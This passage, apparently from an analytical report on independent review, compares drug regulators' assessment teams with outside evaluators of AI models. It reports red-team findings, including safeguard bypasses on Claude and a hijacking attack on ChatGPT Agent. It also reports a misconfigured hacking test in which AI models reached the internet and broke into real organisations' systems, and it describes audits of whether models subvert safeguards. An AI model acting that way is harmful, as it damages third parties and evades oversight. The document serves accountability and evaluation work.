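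Officials nearly missed the danger because of how they first counted the cases. By 10 March, the EMA had received reports of 30 clotting events among about five million recipients of the vaccine (*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*), and it concluded that this was no more than in the general population. If one adult in a thousand has a clot in a normal year, about 190 of five million people would have one in any two weeks, too many for a few extra cases to be noticeable. Doctors noticed the extra cases because the patients also had too few platelets, which help blood to clot, making clots especially unexpected.

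Teams in Norway and Germany separately identified an immune reaction as the likely cause, within about a day of each other. In April, the EMA listed the condition as a very rare side effect. By one British count, 168 people had developed it and 32 had died. Britain had given more than 20 million first doses, so this was about eight cases per million. Descriptions of individual patients helped regulators understand the danger, but a government's decision to suspend a vaccine doesn't include those descriptions. A secret simultaneous vote among the 27 health ministers would have stopped them from copying one another, but they would not have learned about the platelets from it.

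### Two assessment teams at the EMA

When a company applies to sell a new medicine across the EU, the EMA's committee for human medicines appoints two of its members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, to each lead an assessment team. According to EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*, a guide for patients, each team writes a report on the medicine's effects, the weaknesses in the data and the questions the company should answer. At least one other committee member checks the reasoning in both reports. The remaining members comment, and the committee then discusses the medicine in full.

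TOPRA's *Key steps and considerations of the EU centralised procedure* (2019), written for people who work in drug regulation, describes the rapporteur's and co-rapporteur's reports as independent reviews. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the two share their reports with the whole committee after their initial evaluation, so the committee has two written opinions before its main discussion. This timing doesn't guarantee that the opinions are independent, because the two teams could compare notes while writing. If they did, agreement between the reports would be weaker confirmation.

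Even teams that never spoke would rely mainly on the same evidence, because both assess the same application and the company supplies the trials in it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, two teams provide only about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. If the trials were too small to reveal a side effect, both teams will miss it. A second team is more useful for catching a misreading of the data or a question that the first team forgot to ask.

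The rest of the committee is in a worse position, because a member who receives two reports in favour of a medicine has seen two approvals before speaking, like the third panel member in the basic model. The reports give reasons as well as verdicts, so she can check the points she knows most about. She could also write down her own view of the main risks before opening the reports, though few members could study a full application for every medicine.

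The EMA's committee, not the company, appoints the assessors, using the criteria in the agency's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology*. AI developers, by contrast, mostly still choose who examines them.

### Government tests and legal duties for AI

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models, now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint pre-release test, published in November 2024, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers measured the model's skill at biology, hacking and software engineering, and found that users could trick it into giving answers its safeguards should have blocked. Testing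 together lets each institute use the other's skills, but it produces one finding instead of two separate ones.

These institutes can gather evidence that the developer doesn't have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and this attack worked about half the time. If they had reported their first conclusion, anyone relying on it would have wrongly believed the flaws were harmless.

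OpenAI tested its models with both institutes under voluntary agreements, so it could have declined. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access to its next model has some reason to word its criticism gently, even if nobody asks it to.

The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons, without the developer's permission. The Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself. However, the alert goes to the Commission, not the public, and the experts have no automatic right to examine unreleased models. They may ask the Commission to request information for them, but they must give a well-supported reason, which is hard to do without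 the information they are requesting.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor usually compares what a company did with what it promised, so she starts from the company's documents. She may find that staff skipped a required test, but she is less likely to notice that a required test measured the wrong thing, unless she is told to estimate the risk herself.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

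METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. For the first review, in October 2025, METR worked with existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It could also draw on its earlier measurements of the length of tasks that Claude models can complete.

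METR's reviewers read Anthropic's argument before forming their own view, but they still disagreed with it publicly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. This criticism was of the argument, so the conclusion could still be right.

Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) then published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers thought before and after the exchange. The IDEA protocol keeps the same kind of record by collecting estimates twice. However, readers could not see much of the evidence, because the report relied on internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, and gave only summaries of the results.

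### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, but two months later the two companies' arrangements looked quite different.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to share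 information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic first named as an embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies.

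On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which specialises in studying AI deception, will have six people inside the company for four months, so its work should run into 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour are good enough. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

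Four months is long by past standards. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers about the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release, the answers included "more than two weeks" and "more than three weeks".

The four assessments are narrow in scope, though, and thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects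 the relationships to deepen.

An engineer with a vague doubt about a test is unlikely to raise it with an assessor if her employer will hear about the conversation first. She may be even more careful because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated grounds involved sharing information during an outside safety project, though it is unclear whether the dismissals were justified.

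| Arrangement | Can judge before seeing the developer's conclusion | Has evidence of its own | Can publish a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government tests | Yes, given early access | Yes, from its own tests and attacks | Has published findings, under voluntary agreements |
| EU scientific panel | Yes | Little, unless the Commission obtains it | Sends it to the Commission |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | No | Some | Yes, and has done so |
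| METR inside Anthropic | Yes, if it records its view early | Yes, with broad access | Yes, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | Limited | Only with approval |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Partly | Yes, within an agreed scope | Yes, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No, because it examines OpenAI's own tests | Yes, from selected models | Not about models used only inside OpenAI |

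Apollo is marked "Partly" because of how its task is worded. It will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. Apollo can reject these claims, but all four state the reassuring answer. Asking reviewers for the probability that a model has attempted subversion would not hint at the answer the company wants.

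Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what it could not check. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If Apollo reports no sign of subversion, readers can find out whether it looked everywhere or only at the records OpenAI supplied.

The METR team inside Anthropic is better placed than earlier reviewers to form its own view, because it can study the evidence while Anthropic is still working on its next risk report. If the team wrote down an estimate before reading the company's draft and published it alongside its final estimate, outsiders could see how much the draft had influenced it. This would take little extra work, since the team has to form an opinion anyway.

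METR now works inside both companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it also works with Google and Meta. METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work, even with METR colleagues on other projects for the company. This rule protects secrets and may prevent one team's verdict from influencing another's. But the teams share training and methods, so they could still make the same mistakes.

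### One contractor and four developers

A shared supplier of tests caused this kind of joint failure in 2026. Irregular, an Israeli company with a few dozen employees, tests how well AI models can hack. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models*, Irregular usually tells a model that it is in a sealed environment and instructs it to attack a target there, then judges how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands.

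A configuration mistake in the environment gave models from several developers access to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's model hacked a website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic was the first to notice, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. While analysing data, its staff began to suspect that Claude had reached the internet, and they told Irregular.

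*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the affected developers in late July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta then went public one at a time by early August, and Google followed in September. After those three disclosures but before Google's, a journalist asked Irregular whether other clients had been affected, and the company would not say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

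Suppose each developer's test has a 5% chance of such a mistake. If four developers hired four contractors who made mistakes independently, all four tests would fail together about six times in a million. If they all used the same contractor's set-up, all four would fail together 5% of the time. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so sharing a contractor leaves no single developer worse off, but it leaves a regulator who relies on the four companies to check one another much worse off.

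A hidden mistake in the other direction would be more dangerous. If Irregular's environment had made hacking harder than it really is, four developers would have received reassuring results, and each could have cited the others' results as confirmation. There would have been no break-in to give anyone a reason to look for the fault.

The right way to count the disclosures depends on the question. They show one configuration mistake, not four. They also show how several models behaved once they had internet access. Each model provides some separate evidence about that behavior, but similar training makes the evidence less than fully independent.

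The one benefit of sharing a contractor was that a single discovery exposed the problem everywhere. Meta learned of its own incident from Irregular. A developer with a separate contractor might have kept making the same mistake for months. The benefit depends on the contractor telling every client quickly, and on clients telling the public. If each safety report named the firm that ran the tests and the software it used, readers could see which results might be wrong for the same reason.

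The developers could also have monitored the tests themselves. Experts cited by Globes said this would have revealed the internet connection in time to stop the tests, but the developers had trusted Irregular's assurance that the environment was closed. A developer that hires an outside tester should still check the test conditions, preferably with staff who haven't read the tester's description of them.

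### Asking experts about AI risk

When nobody can test a danger directly, a regulator can ask experts for probabilities. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, published a survey on AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed strong safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA.

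Most of the experts thought models would need years to reach this level on the test, but a trial run alongside the survey suggested that one already had. Because the institute had asked about AI progress and biological risk separately, a regulator could discard the outdated forecast and still use the experts' judgment of how reaching that level would affect biological risk.

Long discussion doesn't always bring experts closer to agreement. In a study the same institute published in 2024, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks examining one another's arguments, and neither side moved much. At the end, the median member of the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average of these figures is about 10% and their geometric mean is about 1.5%, so the choice of formula changes the answer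 more than sixfold. A regulator who received only one of these averages would not know that hardly anyone in the study believed it.

The two sides disagreed because they interpreted the same facts differently, not because private information was lost, since both had ample time to share what they knew. Sealed estimates can reveal such a disagreement but cannot settle who is right. The participants therefore also looked for nearer-term events whose outcomes the two sides predicted differently, so that later evidence might at least change one side's mind.

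In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues showed experts results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models, and asked them to use these to estimate real-world risk. Reviewers at AI companies also have to estimate the chance of harm from test scores, usually without writing down how they did it. A regulator could give both the company's reviewers and an outside panel the same scores and ask each group to make this estimate separately. If the two groups disagreed, the scores could not be the cause, so they could focus their discussion on the assumptions that link the scores to harm.

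### Choosing a remedy

The cases in this section needed different remedies. In the hours after the second 737 MAX crash, most authorities had no private evidence, so hiding their decisions from one another would have made little difference. Publishing the FAA's estimate after the first crash could have changed their decisions. The Irregular tests needed a second test environment, which no voting procedure can provide. The following table compares the main remedies against four conditions an organiser can check in advance.

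| Remedy | Private evidence exists | Outcomes are observable | Time allows | Secrecy permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting at the same time | Required | Not required | Takes minutes | Works behind closed doors |
| Sealed estimates before discussion | Required | Not required, but outcomes show whether discussion helped | Takes from an hour to several weeks | Works behind closed doors, though a court may obtain the records |
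| Least senior speaks first | Required, and junior members must hold some of it | Not required | Takes no extra time | Works behind closed doors |
| Publishing the evidence | Required | Not required | Takes days or longer to prepare and read | Fails if the evidence is dangerous or confidential, unless trusted outsiders can read it |
| Paying or promoting accurate forecasters | Helpful, and payment can encourage people to look for it | Required, and often enough to separate skill from luck | Takes months or years | Whoever scores the forecasts must see incident records |
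| Peer prediction | Required, from several people judging the same case | Not required | Takes as long as several separate reviews | Reports can stay sealed |
| Second team with its own data and methods | Not required, because the team creates new evidence | Not required | Takes weeks or months | More people must have access to the system |
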